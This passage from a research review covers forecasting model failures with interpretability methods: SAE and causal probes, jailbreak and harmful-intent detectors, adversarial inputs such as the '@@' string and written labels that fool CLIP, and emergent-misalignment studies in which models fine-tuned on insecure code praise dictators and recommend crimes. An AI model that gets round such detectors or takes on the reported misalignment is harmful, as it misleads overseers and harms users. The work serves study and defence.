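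The results are therefore stronger as scientific evidence than as support for a practical tool. Results from more than one method support the claim that features with a causal role in right answers remain informative under shift. Even an ordinary correctness probe did better when Huang and colleagues placed it at the location of a causal variable, averaging 0.78 across the ten shifts, compared with 0.71 at the last token. Higher accuracy in simulating swaps also tended to accompany higher accuracy in predicting errors, although some early-layer activations had strong causal effects but predicted errors poorly. The model probably computes those early variables correctly whether or not its final answer is right.

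All ten shifts involved the same 8-billion-weight model. On a model with 70 billion weights, the researchers tested confidence but not counterfactual simulation, which would have taken too much compute. The test sets were also balanced, although some errors are rare. On longer Harry Potter passages the model fails about 4 times in 100, so even a method that ranks outputs well could raise more false alarms than true ones.

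### SAE features as detectors

DAS requires someone to propose the variables before looking for them. SAEs extract features without this step, which would make them easier to apply to tasks that nobody has analysed. Several research groups have asked whether classifiers built on SAE features stay accurate on unfamiliar data. These classifiers detect properties of the text, not errors in the model's answers, but a flag for wrong answers built on SAE features would also need to stay accurate on such data.

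Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, assembled 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is grammatical. They built each sparse autoencoder (SAE) probe by fitting a logistic regression to the SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The baseline was a logistic regression on the language model's raw activations. The researchers had expected the SAE probes to do better in difficult conditions, because a classifier that relies on a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

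Eight of the tasks had a shifted test set. Three of these translated the text, three altered people's names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two used harder versions of standard language tests. The baseline generally did better than the SAE probes on the shifted data.

For example, a single SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC-ROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 on French text. When the researchers tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the feature responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for the English text it was based on but didn't indicate how the feature would behave on French text.

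Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether SAE probes fail because they include irrelevant features. They had one AI model describe the eight features in a probe and another rank them by relevance to the task. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUC-ROC on shifted data by 0.024 for the "living room" task and by 0.052 for a test of whether a passage answers a question. These gains are small compared with the losses caused by the shift, so most of the loss came from features that looked relevant.

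In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result on a task closer to safety monitoring. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests to the chat model Gemma 2 9B. Some requests included jailbreaks, instructions designed to get around a model's safety training. The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other datasets and used jailbreaks that the probes had not seen. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as requests for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question.

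A linear probe on the raw activations scored 1.0 in distribution and 0.999 out of distribution. Probes that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data well. Probes that used around 20 features were nearly perfect in distribution, but their scores fell more than the linear probe's out of distribution, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

Another of their experiments points to one cause. They trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. This lowered AUC-ROC by only 0.0018 in distribution, but by 0.048 out of distribution. Further training of the SAE on chat data reduced the out-of-distribution drop to 0.039. The SAE had therefore discarded information that mattered much more on unfamiliar requests than on familiar ones, and an in-distribution test would have missed almost all of the damage.

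SAEs did help find a flaw in the training data. Their features showed that only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have separated the classes by detecting question marks. Smith and colleagues removed this clue before the comparison, which probably made the linear probe more robust too. Kantamneni and colleagues found that they could detect such flaws without SAEs, by looking at the text that an ordinary probe responds to most strongly.

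The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that these experiments are weak evidence about whether SAEs find the right features. Marks argued that even a perfect set of features might not make a sparse classifier generalise better than a dense one, and that a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to choose which to keep or remove. Neel Nanda, a co-author of both studies, replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and that a large gap suggests SAEs are not finding the right concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something close to Marks's test, using an AI model instead of people to choose irrelevant features to remove, but removing them helped only a little.

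Another reader pointed out that the model's concept may differ slightly from the one in the labels. An SAE feature that captures the model's version of "harmful" could match human labels less well but better predict when the model will refuse. Predicting refusals matters more for forecasting behaviour, and neither study tested how well SAE features do this.

SAEs also seem to miss features. In an artificial setting where the true features were known, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of them, while accounting for about 71 per cent of the variation in activations.

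These negative results are compatible with those of Huang and colleagues, because the two lines of work chose features differently. DAS keeps directions that change the answer when swapped, whereas the SAE probes used features that were correlated with a label in the training data. The last-token probe also went wrong on lira prices because it relied on a correlation in familiar data. Selecting SAE features by their causal effect might work better, but linear probes on raw activations are hard to beat, at least for detecting harmful intent.

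### Counting active features

Another approach is to count how many SAE features are active, regardless of what they mean. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, reasoned that when activations are unlike those an SAE was trained on, the SAE should need more features to describe them or describe them less accurately. The count doesn't depend on any particular feature, so it avoids the problem that two SAEs trained on the same data can find different features.

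Researchers trained a small transformer on simple children's stories that should contain no typos, then added typos to make the input clearly unfamiliar. In the sixth of the network's eight layers, the number of active features rose almost steadily with the share of misspelled words, and was nearly 30 per cent higher when every word had a typo.

They then added typos to MMLU questions. With typos in 5 per cent of words, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7 to 51.0 per cent. The accuracy of two OpenAI models also fell, from 82.1 to 74.9 per cent for GPT-4o mini and from 91.3 to 86.5 per cent for GPT-5-thinking-nano. More typos again meant more active features in the Llama model, the only one of the three whose activations the researchers could read.

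Suresh and colleagues combine the two signs of unfamiliar input in an "energy score":

E(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σᵢ zᵢ log[(1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ].

The first term is the SAE's reconstruction error for the activation vector x, divided by s, the median error on the SAE's training data. In the second term, zᵢ is how strongly feature i is active and pᵢ is the fraction of training examples on which it was active. Rarer features get more weight. With natural logarithms, a feature active on 1 per cent of training examples has a weight of about 4.6, and one active on half of them has a weight of zero. In the small transformer, the average score was 527.9 on clean stories and 568.7 when half the words had typos. When a fifth of the words had typos, the scores overlapped considerably with those for clean text.

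The energy score measures how unusual an input is to the model, not whether the model's answer is wrong. Typos raise the number of active features and lower accuracy, so accuracy falls as the number of active features rises. This doesn't show that, among questions with the same number of typos, the model is more likely to be wrong on those with more active features. A flag for individual errors would have to separate right answers from wrong ones among such questions, and to be worth using here, it would also have to predict errors better than a spellchecker.

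The jailbreak results are closer to a prediction about individual outputs. Suresh and colleagues took the 100 features most correlated with successful jailbreaks and found that an average of 10.2 were active when a jailbreak succeeded and 5.3 when it failed. Some difference was bound to appear because they chose the features for their correlation with success. This objection applies less to their finding that successful jailbreaks activated more features overall.

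### A competition to predict lost accuracy

All the methods so far use the model's activations on the unfamiliar input. The AIMO Interpretability Challenge, the 2026 competition on olympiad problems, is closer to forecasting because entrants are not given the altered problems. Each case consists of a problem, a model that solves it and a type of alteration. The correct label is 0 if the model fails on most of the altered versions and 1 otherwise.

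Štefánik and colleagues generate the versions by turning each problem into a template with a short program that calculates the answer. In one geometry problem, for example, the three side lengths of a triangle can vary within stated limits. The organisers can therefore produce as many new versions as they need. They plan to leave out cases where a model's failures are inconsistent.

The plan provides 150 problems for training and 30 unpublished ones for the final test. With at least eight models, this gives about 1,200 training cases and 240 test cases. Entries run on the organisers' computers without internet access, and their score is the share of test cases they classify correctly. One track includes the largest models, and another is limited to models with fewer than 10 billion weights so that entrants can practically use methods such as SAEs.

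With 240 cases, an accuracy of about 65 per cent has a margin of error of roughly 6 points, even if the cases are independent. The cases come from 30 problems and a handful of models, so the real margin is probably wider, and small differences between entries will be weak evidence that one is better than another.

The rules let entrants use weights, activations, token probabilities and any other statistics of the model's behaviour. An entry could therefore win without explaining any mechanism, just as the organisers' confidence-based classifier beat a probe in the early trial. This makes the competition a useful comparison between mechanistic methods and simpler ones. The organisers scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026 and a workshop for 11 or 12 December, but no results appear to have been public by 5 December.

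## Inputs built to cause a predicted failure

A direct way to test an explanation of a model is to use it to design an unusual input on which the model should fail, then run the model on that input. If it fails as predicted, the result is better evidence for the explanation when similar inputs that the explanation doesn't single out leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

### A string that disrupts line breaks

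Many documents in a language model's training data, such as emails and source code, break their lines at a fixed width. To continue such a document, the model has to predict a newline when the next word won't fit, although its input is only a list of tokens, with no visual layout. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) worked out how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

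Their main example is a passage with a limit of 50 characters per line. The last line has reached 42 characters and the next word should be "aluminum", which with a space would make 51, so the model should start a new line. It does so in four steps:

1. Attention heads in the early layers add up the lengths of the tokens since the last newline, which gives the current character count.
2. A similar process counts the characters between earlier newlines, which gives the line width.
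3. "Boundary heads" compare the two numbers. Each head attends strongly to the previous newline when the count falls short of the width by a certain amount. Several heads with different offsets together indicate how many characters remain.
4. The model compares the remaining space with the length of the word it is about to produce, and predicts a newline if the word is too long.

The model represents the count as a position along a curve in activation space. Six dimensions contain 95 per cent of the variation between the average activations for counts from 1 to 150. When Gurnee and colleagues changed the activations in these dimensions to match a different count, the model's line-breaking changed.

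The counting depends on heads that attend to the previous newline. On a wider range of text, Gurnee and colleagues noticed that some of these heads attended to the string "@@" instead. It is a delimiter in git diffs, which list changes to source code, and there it can make sense to start counting from somewhere other than the newline. If the heads did the same in ordinary prose, "@@" should disrupt the count. The researchers inserted it into the aluminum passage without changing the length of the line. This made the heads attend to "@@" as well as the newline and disrupted the model's prediction of a line break.

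As a control, they inserted 180 different two-character strings at the same positions. In the original passage, the model gave the newline a probability of 0.79. Most strings changed this only moderately, and the newline usually remained the top prediction. A few, including "@@", ">>" and "}}", had a large effect, and most of these were related to code or delimiters. Strings that drew more of the counting heads' attention tended to disrupt the prediction more.

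The effect also appeared when the researchers asked the model directly which of two texts was shorter. Its answers suggest that it measured the text containing "@@" only from that string onwards.

This is one of the clearest cases of predicting behavior from a trained network's mechanism. In the control, inserting two arbitrary characters usually didn't cause the failure. But all 180 strings were tested on one passage, so the experiment doesn't establish how reliably "@@" disrupts line breaks in other documents. Testing strings without an explanation of the mechanism also found several that caused the failure.

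*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that removing a helix-shaped part of a model's character-count representation had little effect within the range of line widths studied, but increased errors as lines became wider. This suggests that, as with the bracket networks, ablating the component only on familiar inputs would have understated its importance on unusual ones.

### Patches that mislead image classifiers

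Researchers had already used this approach on image classifiers. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) mapped the activations in InceptionV1, which sorts photographs into categories. They grouped similar activations from a million training images. For each group, they generated a picture of what the network seemed to be detecting and estimated which categories the group supported.

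Comparing "grey whale" with "great white shark" revealed a detector that seemed to respond to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth and also to the red stitching on a baseball. This suggested that adding a baseball to a photograph of a whale might make the network classify the whale as a shark. A small baseball did so, while a larger one changed the classification to "baseball".

Carter and colleagues then tested sets of ten patches on 1,000 training images from the relevant category. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended category in about two in five images. This rose to about half when the researchers chose the patch size and corner that worked best for each image, but someone making a forecast would not know these in advance. The researchers also compared the patches with random noise, to check that they weren't working only by covering up the original object. Unrelated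 everyday objects would have been a stricter control, since they too might confuse the network.

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, described individual neurons with logical formulas. Their method searches for the formula C that best matches the inputs on which a neuron is active, measured by

IoU = (inputs where the neuron is active and C is true) / (inputs where either holds).

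In a network that classifies scenes, one neuron that supported the category "swimming hole" was described by the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Making the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole changed the network's answer to "grotto". Another neuron supported "clean room" but also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the answer from "corridor" to "clean room".

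The blue-water edit also fooled several other networks trained on the same data. Mu and Andreas suggest that a bias in those data caused the failure. If so, someone who knew the data well could have predicted it without inspecting any network. The igloo did not have the same effect across networks, so it is better evidence that looking inside a particular network can reveal something new.

They found a similar case in a network that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One neuron treated the word "nobody" as a sign of contradiction. Given a first sentence about three women preparing a meal, the network wrongly classified "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" as a contradiction. But earlier researchers had found that "nobody" was strongly associated with contradiction in the training data, so counting words would have led to the same prediction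 with less effort.

These formulas are also incomplete. Even with up to ten concepts, their average IoU in the scene network was only 0.099. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, note that such formulas describe only a neuron's highest activations. Mu and Andreas present selected examples and don't report an overall success rate, though they did vary the size and position of some patches. The igloo worked fairly reliably unless it was too small, but a patch meant to turn "street" into "fire escape" worked less reliably.

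### Written labels that mislead CLIP

CLIP is a model from OpenAI that learned to match images with their captions. Goh, Olah and colleagues found in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) that some of CLIP's neurons respond both to pictures of a thing and to written words associated with it. One neuron responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs. If this neuron helps CLIP recognise piggy banks, writing dollar signs across a photograph of something else should make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank.

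*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* tested such predictions by adding text at eight fixed places on each of 1,000 images. In the cases below, all from that paper, the text changed 7 to 8 per cent of the pixels.

| Text added | Intended category | How the researchers found the text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | Inspecting neurons | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | Searching category names | 62.2% |
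| "meow" | Siamese cat | Inspecting neurons | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | Inspecting neurons | 36.4% |

An attack counted as a success only if the intended category became CLIP's top answer and hadn't been its top answer before the researchers added the text. This makes it unlikely that the text worked just by obscuring the image. But only three of the nine attacks the researchers describe came from inspecting neurons. They found the other six by trying short category names and keeping those that worked.

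The general idea for the attacks didn't require a detailed account of the neurons either. According to the paper's contribution notes, Alec Radford proposed them after the team discovered that CLIP used text to classify images. Anyone who knew this could have guessed that the word "trash" would make CLIP classify an image as a waste container. Inspecting neurons was more useful for less obvious associations, such as the one between dollar signs and piggy banks.

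Later research found the weakness beyond the original examples. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) describe it in both CLIP and SigLIP, a similar model. In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues found that text taken from web graphics was even more effective than earlier written attacks, and that curating the training data made little difference.

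Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) found attention heads in the second half of CLIP's layers that pass information about text in an image to the final classification. Disabling these heads improved accuracy on images with misleading text by up to 22.06 per cent, and lowered it by less than 1 per cent on ordinary images from the same benchmark. This supports the view that CLIP has a separable mechanism for using text, although the researchers already knew about the failure when they looked for its cause.

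### Carries that a small transformer misses

Arithmetic allows more exact predictions, because a proposed algorithm implies a specific answer to every sum. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, studied a one-layer transformer that adds two five-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it has to compute the leading digits before it writes the lower ones. A person adding on paper would normally start at the right and carry leftwards.

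Let s_i be the sum of the two digits in column i, counting from the right. For most answer digits, Quirke and Barez found that the network computes

a_i = (s_i + [s_{i−1} ≥ 10] + [s_{i−1} = 9 and s_{i−2} ≥ 10]) mod 10,

where each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The first bracket covers a carry from the next column to the right. The second covers a carry that starts one column further away and passes through a column that sums to nine. Disabling the attention head that adds a column's own digits raised the loss, a measure of error, from 0.05 to 3.7 on sums without carries. Disabling either of the others raised it only to 0.08. Quirke and Barez did not test their account of how the network's final stage combines the three pieces of information.

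The formula gives the right answer for 45 + 55 = 100, where the carry from the units passes through one column that sums to nine. In 445 + 555, the carry passes through two such columns. The network would need information from the units column to get the thousands digit right, but the formula uses only the hundreds and the tens. Both sum to nine, so the formula produces no carry and gives 0000 instead of 1000.

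The network did have high loss on sums like this. The paper's introduction says that analysis predicted the failure before experiments confirmed it. But the failure also appears in the paper's plots of training loss, which come before its full account of the algorithm, so the order of discovery is unclear. Long carries are an obvious test for anyone who understands addition, but the mechanism adds a precise boundary, since the network should handle one nine but not two.

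These sums aren't strictly out of distribution either. Quirke and Barez increased the number of long carries in the training data because they are so rare. The network failed on a type of example it had seen, so the forecast was about rare inputs more than about a new source of data.

The formula also doesn't seem to predict the exact wrong answer. For 555 + 446, it gives 0001 instead of 1001. A follow-up paper, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024), gives the one-layer network's answer as 0901. The formula correctly implies that the leading digit will be wrong, but it misses the error in the hundreds digit.

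The follow-up paper used networks with two or three layers and trained them on more long carries. Of 46 networks, 29 made fewer than ten errors in a million test questions. These networks classify each column as producing a carry, not producing one, or uncertain because its digits sum to nine, then use the columns to the right to resolve the uncertainty. The diagnosis led to a successful fix, but both the networks and the training data changed, so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

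### Arithmetic in language models

Large language models may not add in this way. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes their arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics", in which individual neurons raise the scores of particular answers when a calculation has some simple property. Some neurons respond when the result falls within a certain range, and others when its digits match a pattern.

For 47 + 38, for example, one group of neurons might favour answers between 80 and 90, and another might favour answers that end in 5. Together they would pick out 85. If the first group didn't respond strongly enough, the model might answer 75 or 95. If this account is right, wrong answers will often have the correct last digit or be about the correct size, and errors will be scattered across many kinds of sum, wherever the heuristics are weak. An algorithm with a limit on carries would instead fail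 consistently on one recognisable kind of sum.

One could compare the two accounts by testing models on sums of equal length, with and without long carries. Both may be partly right. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found a carrying mechanism in small transformers and suggestive evidence of it in three language models with about 7 billion weights each. If a model adds mostly by heuristics, though, it is harder to build a sum that the model will get wrong. A forecaster would have to know how many separate neurons respond to that sum, and it would be easier to ask the model for the answer.

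### Selected successes and cheaper searches

A few successful examples are weak evidence if nobody knows how many attempts failed. Suppose a researcher tries 20 patches, and each has a 10 per cent chance of changing a network's answer for reasons unrelated to the explanation. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. If the researcher published only the patches that worked, a poor explanation would look good.

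The studies differ in how well they deal with this problem. Gurnee and colleagues tested a large set of strings and describe the overall pattern, including the many strings that had little effect. Carter and colleagues say that some comparisons between categories revealed no useful patches and that many features in their map might not work. They also report that adding noodles to a frying pan did less than expected to make the network classify the image as a wok. The noodle features did lie closer to the middle of the comparison, which fits a smaller effect, but they offered that explanation after seeing the result. The examples from Mu and Andreas and the attacks on CLIP are mostly successes, so they show that such failures exist but not how often a prediction based on a neuron comes true.

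Automated search is usually a better way to find failures. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial patches, which a computer optimises to change a network's answer, work far more reliably than their hand-made ones. *Pixels still beat text* compares handwritten labels with small pixel changes that follow the gradient, the direction that changes CLIP's answer fastest. On a set of small images, the pixel changes very easily switched CLIP from one category to another.

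An explanation can still be useful when search takes less effort. It can suggest a whole class of inputs, such as code delimiters or sums with two nines in a row, where a search may return only separate examples. It can also reveal a failure that nobody had thought to search for, as Carter and colleagues say their map did. The important test of the explanation itself is whether the inputs it selects cause the predicted failure more often than similar inputs chosen without it. Comparing them with optimised attacks measures how well they work as attacks, but a poor attack can still be good evidence about the mechanism.

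### How often the failure would occur

Finding an input that causes a failure doesn't show how often the failure will occur in use. Few people write "@@" in ordinary prose, and photographs rarely have "trash" written across them eight times. But an attacker can supply such inputs repeatedly, and OpenAI found that even a photograph of a handwritten label could often fool CLIP. The failure rate therefore depends on who supplies the inputs as well as on the model.

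The addition network is unusual because its formula can be turned into an estimated error rate. If the digits are random, a column sums to nine 10 per cent of the time and produces a carry by itself 45 per cent of the time. In a five-digit sum, a carry can start in any of three columns and then pass through two nines. The formula would therefore be wrong on

3 × 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.35 per cent

of sums. The real rate could be lower, because Quirke and Barez think the network uses a better method for the first two answer digits. The estimate is close to the 99 per cent accuracy that the follow-up paper reports for the one-layer network.

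The rate could be very different for sums from another source. Suppose someone uses the network to check pairs of numbers that add up to 100,000, such as 64,325 and 35,675. Unless both numbers end in zero, the units column produces a carry and every other column sums to nine, so the formula predicts a wrong answer.

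## Edits to language models guided by an explanation

Researchers can also test an explanation by changing the model. If a component has the role they claim, changing it should have the predicted effect on new inputs as well as on those used to find the component. For example, if a feature makes a classifier rely on gender, removing that feature should help it classify any biography in which gender is misleading.

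An explanation can remain in doubt even after an edit based on it succeeds. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, point out that researchers who check an explanation by editing the model seldom show that the edited component was necessary for the change, or that editing a different component wouldn't have worked just as well. A useful test compares the edit with others that the explanation doesn't recommend.

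### Removing gender from a profession classifier

The method SHIFT is a precedent for Sam Marks's suggestion that people should choose which SAE features a classifier may use. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested SHIFT in *Sparse Feature Circuits* on a classifier that reads short biographies and decides whether the person is a professor or a nurse. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could learn to separate them by profession or by gender. The classifier used the activations of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights.

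The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. On this set, a perfect profession classifier would match the profession labels 100 per cent of the time and the gender labels 50 per cent of the time. A classifier that used only gender would do the reverse. The method has four steps:

1. Find the SAE features that contribute most to the classifier's correct answers on the training data.
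2. Look at each feature's strongest examples, and at the words it makes more or less likely, and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, train the classifier again on the original data with those features still missing.

A feature's contribution in step 1 is the increase in −log p when the feature is set to zero, where p is the probability of the correct label. If p falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the contribution is about 0.41. The researchers estimated these values from gradients, because setting each feature to zero separately would have taken too long. They found 67 important features and judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated words in biographies of women.

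| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck, a rival method | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen using the test labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

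This is close to a forecast, because the researchers chose the features without labelled examples that separated gender from profession, and the edited classifier then behaved as their reading of the features implied. The most direct evidence is the fall in gender accuracy, which shows that the removed features carried the information the researchers attributed to them. Choosing features by human judgement also worked as well as choosing 55 features by their measured effect on gender accuracy in the test set. Choosing 55 neurons in a similar way, even with the test labels, reached only 75.5 per cent accuracy on profession.

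SHIFT's main claimed advantage is that its users don't need to know the misleading signal in advance. The experiment doesn't fully test this, because the researchers built the gender problem into the data. Someone who suspected gender from the start could delete names, pronouns and other gendered words from the biographies and retrain. That would be easier, but the experiment doesn't compare SHIFT with it. SHIFT also needs an SAE with suitable features, and an SAE's features depend on the text it was trained on. Climate modellers have applied the same general idea without SAEs, by removing some of a network's inputs.

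### Keeping a direction out of fine-tuning

SHIFT removes something a model has already learned. Another approach is to stop a model from learning it during fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change behaviour far outside that task. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a case that Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, a language model praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Most of the effect disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course.

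Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Its measured rate depends on the questions asked. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions, but 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that two models with the same overall rate may misbehave in entirely different ways, so a single percentage may not show what an edit has changed.

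In concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, researchers identify a direction in activation space that represents an unwanted concept and remove it while the model trains. If v is a direction of length one and h is an activation vector, the model continues its computation with

h_new = h − (v · h)v.

If v is (1, 0) and h is (3, 5), h_new is (0, 5). Training can't use the direction v to reduce the model's errors, so it has to find a solution without it. If the explanation is right, the model should learn the narrow task but not the broad misbehaviour.

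Nadaf tested the same kind of projection on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. To find the directions, Nadaf had the unmodified model read the same response twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected what the model had been told about the speaker. Directions found in four unrelated domains, one of them code, overlapped far more than random ones would. Nadaf fixed the directions before fine-tuning any model to be misaligned, so they could not have been chosen to fit the result.

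Ordinary fine-tuning produced misaligned answers 27.7 per cent of the time. Removing the shared directions throughout training reduced this to zero on all 83 groups of test questions, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding the directions to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised its misalignment from zero to as much as 45.4 per cent, while adding a random vector of the same size had no such effect.

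The edit worked, but it also removed what the model was supposed to learn. A measure of how closely the model followed its narrow training fell from 0.902 to 0.000, although Nadaf had set a maximum acceptable loss of five points. This measure and the measure of broad misbehaviour come from the same alignment score, so anything that made all the answers more responsible would have lowered both. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the directions carry only the broad misbehaviour. It is also unsurprising that a direction extracted from reckless speakers makes a model reckless. Removing the directions after training, while a model answers questions, gives better evidence that fine-tuned models use them. This eliminated 36 per cent of the misalignment, while removing random directions eliminated almost none, but most of the behaviour remains unexplained.

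*BLOCK-EM* (2026) identified a small set of features that controlled misaligned behaviour and penalised the model for strengthening them during fine-tuning. Across six training domains, this cut emergent misalignment by up to 95 per cent without harming the target task. The study used separate data to choose the features and to evaluate the edit. With longer fine-tuning, however, the misalignment returned, apparently through other features or layers. The blocked features were therefore not the only route to the behaviour, much as GPT-2 small had other heads that could copy a name when its usual ones were missing.

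How a direction is suppressed also matters. Nadaf, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) repeated the projection on models of two other sizes, and misalignment fell in both. But when they pushed a 7-billion-weight model's activations away from the direction during training instead of projecting it out, misalignment rose from 24 to 51 per cent. They think training compensated for the push. This comes from one run per condition, but it shows why predicting the effect of interfering with a direction may require predicting how training will respond, as well as knowing what the direction represents.

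An edit to a larger model partly succeeded. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. They then added an "honesty" direction taken from the original model. Two versions of this edit lowered the rate to 24.2 and 20.8 per cent. They also raised the model's score on a test of honesty to 79.4 and 74.6 per cent, compared with 56.3 per cent for the original model. The direction therefore still affected honesty after fine-tuning, as the researchers had supposed, but adding it did not return the rate of misaligned answers to zero.

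Stopping fine-tuning early requires no explanation of the model, and *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that it avoided emergent misalignment completely in most cases while keeping over 90 per cent of the performance on the target task. It worked for insecure code but not for reckless medical advice, where misalignment appeared early and the model couldn't learn the task without becoming misaligned. An internal edit would be most valuable in cases like the medical one, provided that it preserved performance on the target task.

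### Forecasting the effects of fine-tuning

Directions of this kind can also help predict what fine-tuning will do before anyone runs it. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors for this purpose in 2025. A persona vector is a direction that represents a trait, such as a tendency to flatter the user. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a typical way to find one. Researchers write five system prompts that encourage a trait and five that encourage its opposite, combine each with 30 questions, and record the model's activations just before it answers. The direction is

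d = (m₊ − m₋) / ‖m₊ − m₋‖,

where m₊ and m₋ are the average activations under the two sets of prompts.

Researchers can score a dataset by running the original model on the training answers and on its own answers to the same questions, then comparing how far its activations lie along d for each set. If the training answers average 3 and the model's own answers average 1, the score is 2, which predicts that fine-tuning will strengthen the trait. *Trait-space Monitoring* instead projects the model's activations onto d at successive points during training. This can reveal a change early, but it doesn't forecast the change from the original model.

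Researchers use persona vectors to predict which trait will grow during fine-tuning, and other measurements to predict which questions will bring out the misbehaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measures how far a new prompt's activation lies from the average activation over the training prompts, using the model before fine-tuning. In each of twelve settings, prompts further from the training data were less likely to produce misaligned answers after fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations recorded before narrow fine-tuning could predict detailed alignment scores after it.

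These are forecasts, since the fine-tuned model has not yet seen the question, but they don't depend on much of an explanation. Distance from the training data measures similarity in the model's activations, and the wording of the prompts might provide much of the same information. A comparison with similarity scores from an unrelated text model would show how much using this model's activations improves the forecast.

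Nadaf's forecast uses gradients. For each test question i, let M_i be the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one. If u is the first change that training would make to the weights, the predicted movement is

R_i = ∇M_i · u,

which is positive when the first step favours the misaligned answer. Across questions, R_i had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual movement of M_i over as many as 375 training steps. But most of what it predicted was how easily the answers to each question shift under any fine-tuning, including on the harmless educational version of the code. When a judge model read the answers, the models trained on insecure code were misaligned 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time and those trained on educational code 4.5 to 8.0 per cent. The forecast was informative about questions, then, but it would have been a poor guide to which dataset was dangerous.

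Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, provide a useful set of simpler predictors. They fine-tuned three models on 50 examples of one of 24 traits at a time and measured how the others changed. The table gives the rank correlation between each predictor and those changes.

| Predictor | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
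| System prompt that asks the model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning towards the trait | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, given a description of the experiment | Up to 0.35 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| Side effects in the opposite direction, from the second trait to the first | 0.18 |

Fine-tuning other models takes about as much compute as running the actual fine-tuning, but using a system prompt takes little. Anyone proposing persona vectors as a forecasting tool should compare them with a system prompt. The side effects are also hard to guess. For example, training a model to be cooperative made it more willing to comply with harmful requests, which is the opposite of what we would expect from human psychology. The comparison doesn't include a projection onto a persona vector, so it doesn't show whether using activations would do better than 0.58.

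### Locating a fact and rewriting it

Traits affect a model's answers on many topics. A single fact seems easier to locate, and researchers have tested more thoroughly whether knowing its location helps them change it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method called causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL should continue with "Seattle". Causal tracing runs the model three times:

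1. Run it normally and record all the activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the representation of "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one activation to its value from the normal run.

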